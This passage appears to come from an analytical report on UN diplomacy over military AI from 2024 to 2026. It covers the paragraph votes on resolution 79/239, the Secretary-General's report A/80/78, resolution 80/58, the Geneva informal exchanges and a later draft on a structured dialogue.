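The plenary record contains no reasons for the two votes against. Under Assembly practice, delegations normally explain a vote only once, in committee or in plenary. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists Russia among the states that explained their votes in committee, but not North Korea. The best evidence of the objections in the plenary record comes from separate votes on 13 paragraphs, which Russia, Iran and Israel had requested in committee. North Korea took no part in them. These eight are the most revealing:

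| Paragraph | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble 2 | Meaning of "responsible application" | 145–2–5 | Iran, Russia |
| Preamble 8 | Risks, including escalation and an arms race | 145–1–5 | Russia |
| Preamble 9 | Safeguards, including human judgment and control | 143–2–6 | Iran, Russia |
| 1 | International law across the life cycle | 141–0–12 | None |
| 5 | Exchanges on responsible application | 143–2–8 | Iran, Russia |
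| 6 | Help for developing countries | 145–2–6 | Iran, Russia |
| 7 | Report on states' views | 144–2–7 | Argentina, Israel |
| 8 | Views from outside government | 142–1–6 | Russia |

Iran and Russia both voted against four of the 13 paragraphs, the only four that contain the word "responsible". REAIM uses the same word, so the pattern suggests that the two governments may have objected to bringing the summits' vocabulary into the UN. That would not explain all the no votes. Russia alone opposed the list of risks and the invitation to civil society and industry. Argentina and Israel opposed only the request for a report, and both supported the resolution as a whole.

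No state voted against the paragraph on international law, but 12 abstained, including India, Egypt, Cuba and Russia, even though the paragraph added no new rule.

### The case for a text that bans nothing

The resolution is non-binding and prohibits no system or use. The Assembly "encourages" states to take various steps and calls on them to help developing countries, but only "on a voluntary basis".

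This helped to win votes. The 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. China, India and Israel abstained on that resolution but voted for resolution 79/239. Resolution 79/239 received fewer votes in favour because fewer states took part, but 96% of those that voted or abstained supported it, compared with 90% for the autonomous weapons resolution.

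Supporters of starting this way can also point out that many governments had no policy on military AI in 2024. A state that has never considered targeting software would struggle to negotiate limits on it, and may leave the drafting to the few states that already use it. The resolution gave such states a reason to form a view. It also put the subject on the agenda for the following year, when the sponsors introduced a text that set up three days of talks in Geneva.

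This broad support did not last. The United States and Israel voted against that 2025 text, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

The argument against a text like this is that it legitimises military AI, because asking how armies can apply AI responsibly assumes that they will apply it. The Assembly refers to harnessing AI's benefits, including the protection of civilians, but names no use that would be irresponsible in all circumstances. A defence ministry could buy software that lists people as targets and call the purchase "responsible", and nothing in the resolution would clearly contradict it. A government that wanted to outlaw such software could cite nothing in the resolution beyond existing law.

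Mexico may have had a concern of this kind. It supports negotiations on autonomous weapons and voted for the resolution, but abstained on the paragraph defining "responsible application". The plenary record does not include its reason.

The usual reply is that armies were adopting these systems anyway, and the UN would have had even less influence if it had refused to discuss them. That argument is persuasive for a first resolution, but less so if the discussion never produces a limit. Bruun and colleagues found that many of the talks on AI and security in 2025 were still about terminology and identifying concerns. Boulanin also sat on the Global Commission's advisory group, so this criticism does not come from an opponent of the process.

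## The Secretary-General's report and what states did with it

On 12 February 2025, seven weeks after the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, Nakamitsu's office sent every government a note asking for its views on military AI by 11 April. The United Nations issued the resulting report, A/80/78, on 5 June. UN staff prepared the first 14 pages, and the other 137 contain the governments' replies.

Thirty-one states and the European Union met the deadline. Almost half of the 31 states were European, and Egypt was the only African one. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states replied in time for the annex. The United States and North Korea did not, though the office said it would post late replies on its website. Eighteen organisations also replied, including the Red Cross, 12 civil-society groups and one company, Microsoft. The report's statement that "States called for dialogue" therefore refers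 to at most 31 of the UN's 193 members.

### What states wrote

Sections II to VI summarise the governments' replies, and section VII contains Guterres's conclusions. The summary rarely shows how widely governments share a view. Staff wrote "several States" or "some States" without giving numbers, and often used phrases such as "it was suggested" that identify nobody. For example, Argentina suggested in its reply that states should clearly distinguish lethal from non-lethal uses of AI, and warned against premature regulation. The summary includes both points but doesn't name Argentina or show whether any other government agreed.

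States named speed as a chief advantage of AI, but the first concern they listed was that faster operations leave less time for decisions. Several expected AI to make fewer errors than people do, but the listed technical risks include biased data, poorly trained models and "target selection errors". The summary puts these advantages and risks in separate sections and does not weigh them against each other. Weighing them would have required evidence about particular systems.

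States also listed benefits further from combat, including maintenance, bomb disposal, search and rescue, and ceasefire monitoring. Some thought AI could help investigators establish how civilians had died in an attack, and so hold someone responsible. The dangers states listed included an arms race, cyberattacks, election disinformation and help for anyone trying to make biological weapons. They also worried about depending too heavily on outside suppliers, and about a widening gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't.

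States disagreed most about what to do. Some wanted a legally binding framework, while others saw no need for new law at present. Many insisted on human control, but others replied that terms such as "meaningful human control" were poorly defined. Some wanted to hold the discussion in the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons. Others objected that the group's mandate was too narrow and that not every state belonged to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which it meets. Several preferred a new open-ended working group, a type of UN body that any member state can join, though at least one thought it was too early for a new process.

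The replies from Argentina and ICRAC, the group of robot arms control experts, conflict more fundamentally. Argentina called AI, especially in its non-lethal applications, "a legitimate and valuable tool" for national defence and listed intelligence processing as a priority use. It also wanted a guarantee of significant human control. ICRAC argued that producing targets faster makes human judgement meaningless. Both could accept software that schedules repairs, but they would probably disagree about software that searches drone images, because its output may become a target list. Argentina's distinction between lethal and non-lethal uses does not make clear which category such software belongs in.

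### The Secretary-General's conclusions

In section VII Guterres makes seven requests. He addresses the first to states that have nuclear weapons and the others to states in general:

- Agree that humans, and not machines, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Meet existing disarmament and non-proliferation obligations in full, and systematically assess how AI affects those agreements.
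- Examine how civilian AI is merging with military uses.
- Consider transparency and confidence-building measures for particular regions, meaning steps such as exchanging information so that neighbours are less likely to misread each other.
- Hold the discussions at the UN inclusively and constructively.
- Look for ways, including training and other help, to let every state take a meaningful part in them.
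- Study the ideas in the report and, at the Assembly session that opened in September 2025, take "concrete steps" towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

The last request is the only one that Guterres calls a recommendation and the only one with a date. He supports it by arguing that states have mostly discussed military AI outside the UN, while the Assembly has experience setting up talks on new technology that all members can join. He also wants companies and academics involved because they have much of the expertise.

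He is more cautious about conventional warfare. He accepts that AI could benefit both armies and civilians by making operations more accurate, but says the greatest challenge is to preserve human responsibility and accountability. He says international law applies, though "important questions" remain about how. Reports from current wars concern him, particularly those about human control and the use of AI in densely populated areas. He repeats his long-held view that machines with the power and discretion to kill people are "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". But he makes no request about software that proposes targets for a person to approve. A government could do everything he asks and still buy such software without a minimum review time or any other safeguard.

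The nuclear request is also fairly narrow. It concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Assembly's resolution 80/23, adopted later that year, covers the whole command system. Guterres used broader language at the Security Council that September, telling members that humans must always keep authority over "life-and-death decisions" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

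In her speech of 16 October 2025, Nakamitsu passed on Guterres's requests about nuclear decisions, other weapons of mass destruction and civilian AI, and gave the most emphasis to the dedicated process. That process is close to the permanent dialogue that the Global Commission proposed, but Guterres did not ask for anything permanent, so a working group that met for two years and then closed could satisfy his request.

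### Resolution 80/58

By the time she spoke, the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea had put a new draft before the First Committee. They proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, rather than the dedicated process, for states to discuss the Secretary-General's conclusions and possible next steps. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch delegate said that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national policies. The sponsors therefore wanted to go "step by step" and did not "presume a fixed endpoint". The secretariat put the extra cost at about $77,600, mostly for interpretation and other conference services.

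The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, though some accounts, including Klare's, give 5 December, its date of issue. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The sponsors had gained eight votes since 2024 but lost the United States and Israel, which had both supported the first resolution.

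The United States explained its change of vote in committee on 6 November. Its delegate said that the Trump administration would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI", and that the resolution risked starting down a path towards a "global governance regime". The United States argued that trying to determine the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. Klare links this position to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI and to technology executives' complaints about international controls.

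Resolution 80/58 gives the UN no control over any country's AI, so the American objection depends on where the talks might lead. That worry has some basis, because earlier the same morning the committee had approved a permanent UN mechanism on the security of information and communications technology, after many years of talks in temporary groups. But the United States joined the consensus on that text, with reservations about its cost and some of its language, so it was evidently willing to accept a standing UN discussion of that technology but not of military AI.

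The delegate also said that Washington welcomed discussions of military AI outside the UN. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in November 2026, but no written statement released after their talks included this.

India voted for the resolution but abstained on two paragraphs, including the one on international law. *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), from its Permanent Mission to the UN, attributes this to India's position that humanitarian law, the law written for war, governs armed conflict. India "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law" there, including for military AI, and considers human rights law outside the committee's subject. The United States also rejected the reference to human rights law.

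This disagreement could affect decision-support systems. Suppose an army trains targeting software on years of phone records from a city's population. Humanitarian law mainly governs whom the army attacks and how. The right to privacy in human rights law bears directly on whether the army may collect and keep the records. *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, takes the opposite view from India and argues that human rights law applies in war as well as peace, from the development of a system to its use.

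Russia and Iran objected to the word "responsible", as their votes on individual paragraphs had suggested in 2024. Russia told the committee that the sponsors were promoting an "exclusively Western approach" and had ignored its proposal to study how existing law applies to AI-based weapons. It thought the text exaggerated the dangers, since AI can make errors and miscalculation less likely. It also saw little value in paying for a meeting in Geneva when the UN Disarmament Commission, a body of all UN members that makes recommendations by consensus, could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. Iran considered the term "responsible application" ambiguous and restrictive. It added that it was too early to say that international law applied fully to AI.

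Two supporters of the resolution had nearly the opposite complaint. Mexico, which had abstained on the definition of "responsible application" in 2024, said the sponsors had decided what the term meant before member states could agree on it. It also saw an imbalance between countries that already use military AI and those that don't, and regretted the resistance to clear language on human control. Egypt, a member of the sponsors' core group, also wanted stronger wording on human control and said the text should not treat the opportunities as equal to the risks. The sponsors could not satisfy both these governments and Russia with the same wording, and agreeing to hold a meeting let them postpone the choice.

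### The Geneva exchanges

The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026 and, according to Klare, were the first UN gathering of this kind on military AI. They were open to all states, as well as to companies, academics and campaigners, for discussion but not negotiation.

Nakamitsu opened the first day with a video message. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament reports three questions from it, on action, trust and inclusion. The questions on action and inclusion follow closely from Guterres's recommendation a year earlier.

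The programme, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), was more specific, with three of its 13 sessions covering military AI from design to decommissioning. In the session on deployment and use, delegates were to consider decision-support systems and what forms of "supervision, override mechanisms, or decision-validation processes" such software needs. Another session dealt with AI combined with other technologies, including nuclear, chemical and biological ones. Nakamitsu was scheduled to brief delegates on next steps on the last afternoon, this time in person.

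The proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Privacy International wanted a moratorium on AI for the use of force, expressly including decision-support systems, until states had agreed on rules and safeguards. It also asked companies to stop supplying such systems in the meantime.

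These ideas would have different effects on software such as Maven, the American targeting program. A binding ban would require any state that joined it to stop using the program to find targets. A moratorium would suspend that use, perhaps for a long time, because the states with the most to lose could delay the new rules. Under a voluntary pledge, an army could keep using Maven as before by saying that the program only recommends targets and an officer decides whether to kill.

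Participants reached no consensus on any of these measures. According to Klare, Russia adamantly opposed anything binding. But *AI in the Military Domain: Multilateralism at a Crossroad* (Just Security, 2026) reports that Russia submitted a working paper and was willing to join a dialogue if it included all the major powers and worked by consensus. Russia thought such a dialogue could produce practical guiding principles. It called the REAIM summits, to which it was not invited, "destructive".

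Russia again proposed holding the talks in the Disarmament Commission. The choice was awkward because earlier in 2026 the United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on the commission's agenda, and as a result the commission had met only informally to discuss its working methods. Even if the United States dropped its opposition, any single government could block a recommendation there.

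The United States did not attend the exchanges. China attended, supported a new UN process, and accused the United States of supervising its AI companies too weakly. Just Security nevertheless expects China to be cautious about limits that would affect its own military advantages.

Most states wanted a new UN process open to all members, and many favoured an open-ended working group. Just Security argues that the American absence is no reason to wait, since a process is universal if every state can join, even if some do not. That test is reasonable for a discussion but less useful for rules on targeting, because rules that the United States does not accept would not affect Maven. Just Security also suggests that requiring consensus for any outcome might make Russia and the United States more willing to take part. Each could then veto whatever the group produced, an arrangement that has slowed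 the talks on autonomous weapons.

The United States has generally been hostile to a UN role, but with exceptions. UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security during the June meeting, and UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all contributed money. In October the institute announced a forum on military AI within the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. A related project is to write voluntary guidelines for companies. Washington may find a research institute easier to support because it can bring governments together without asking them to vote, but the institute cannot give them a mandate to negotiate.

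Kenya announced at the June meeting that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, so discussion will also continue outside the UN.

### From the exchanges to a structured dialogue

Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed that states use the months after the exchanges to consider what the Assembly should do next. Resolution 80/58 had also asked Nakamitsu's office to provide the First Committee that autumn with what UNODA's page on the exchanges calls "a written factual summary". This request was narrower than the one that led to A/80/78, since it covered what participants had said at a single meeting and did not invite the Secretary-General to draw conclusions.

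The next step was harder because the First Committee meets in October, and the Convention's review conference, which was to decide the future of the autonomous weapons group, would not open until 16 November. A new body on military AI created in October might duplicate work that the conference was about to extend, but if states waited, they could lose a year. Small delegations were already struggling to follow UN working groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons, and had reason to avoid another with an overlapping subject.

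On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a new draft resolution with 171 votes in favour. The 2025 text had received 163 votes in committee according to UN Transcripts, or 166 according to Klare, so support had grown despite the American campaign against a UN role.

The draft provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible use of AI in the military domain, which would continue the discussion begun in Geneva. It keeps the word "responsible", which Russia and Iran had objected to and Mexico wanted states to define together. "Structured dialogue" is a more modest title than "open-ended working group", which many states had asked for in June. The full Assembly still had to approve the dialogue.
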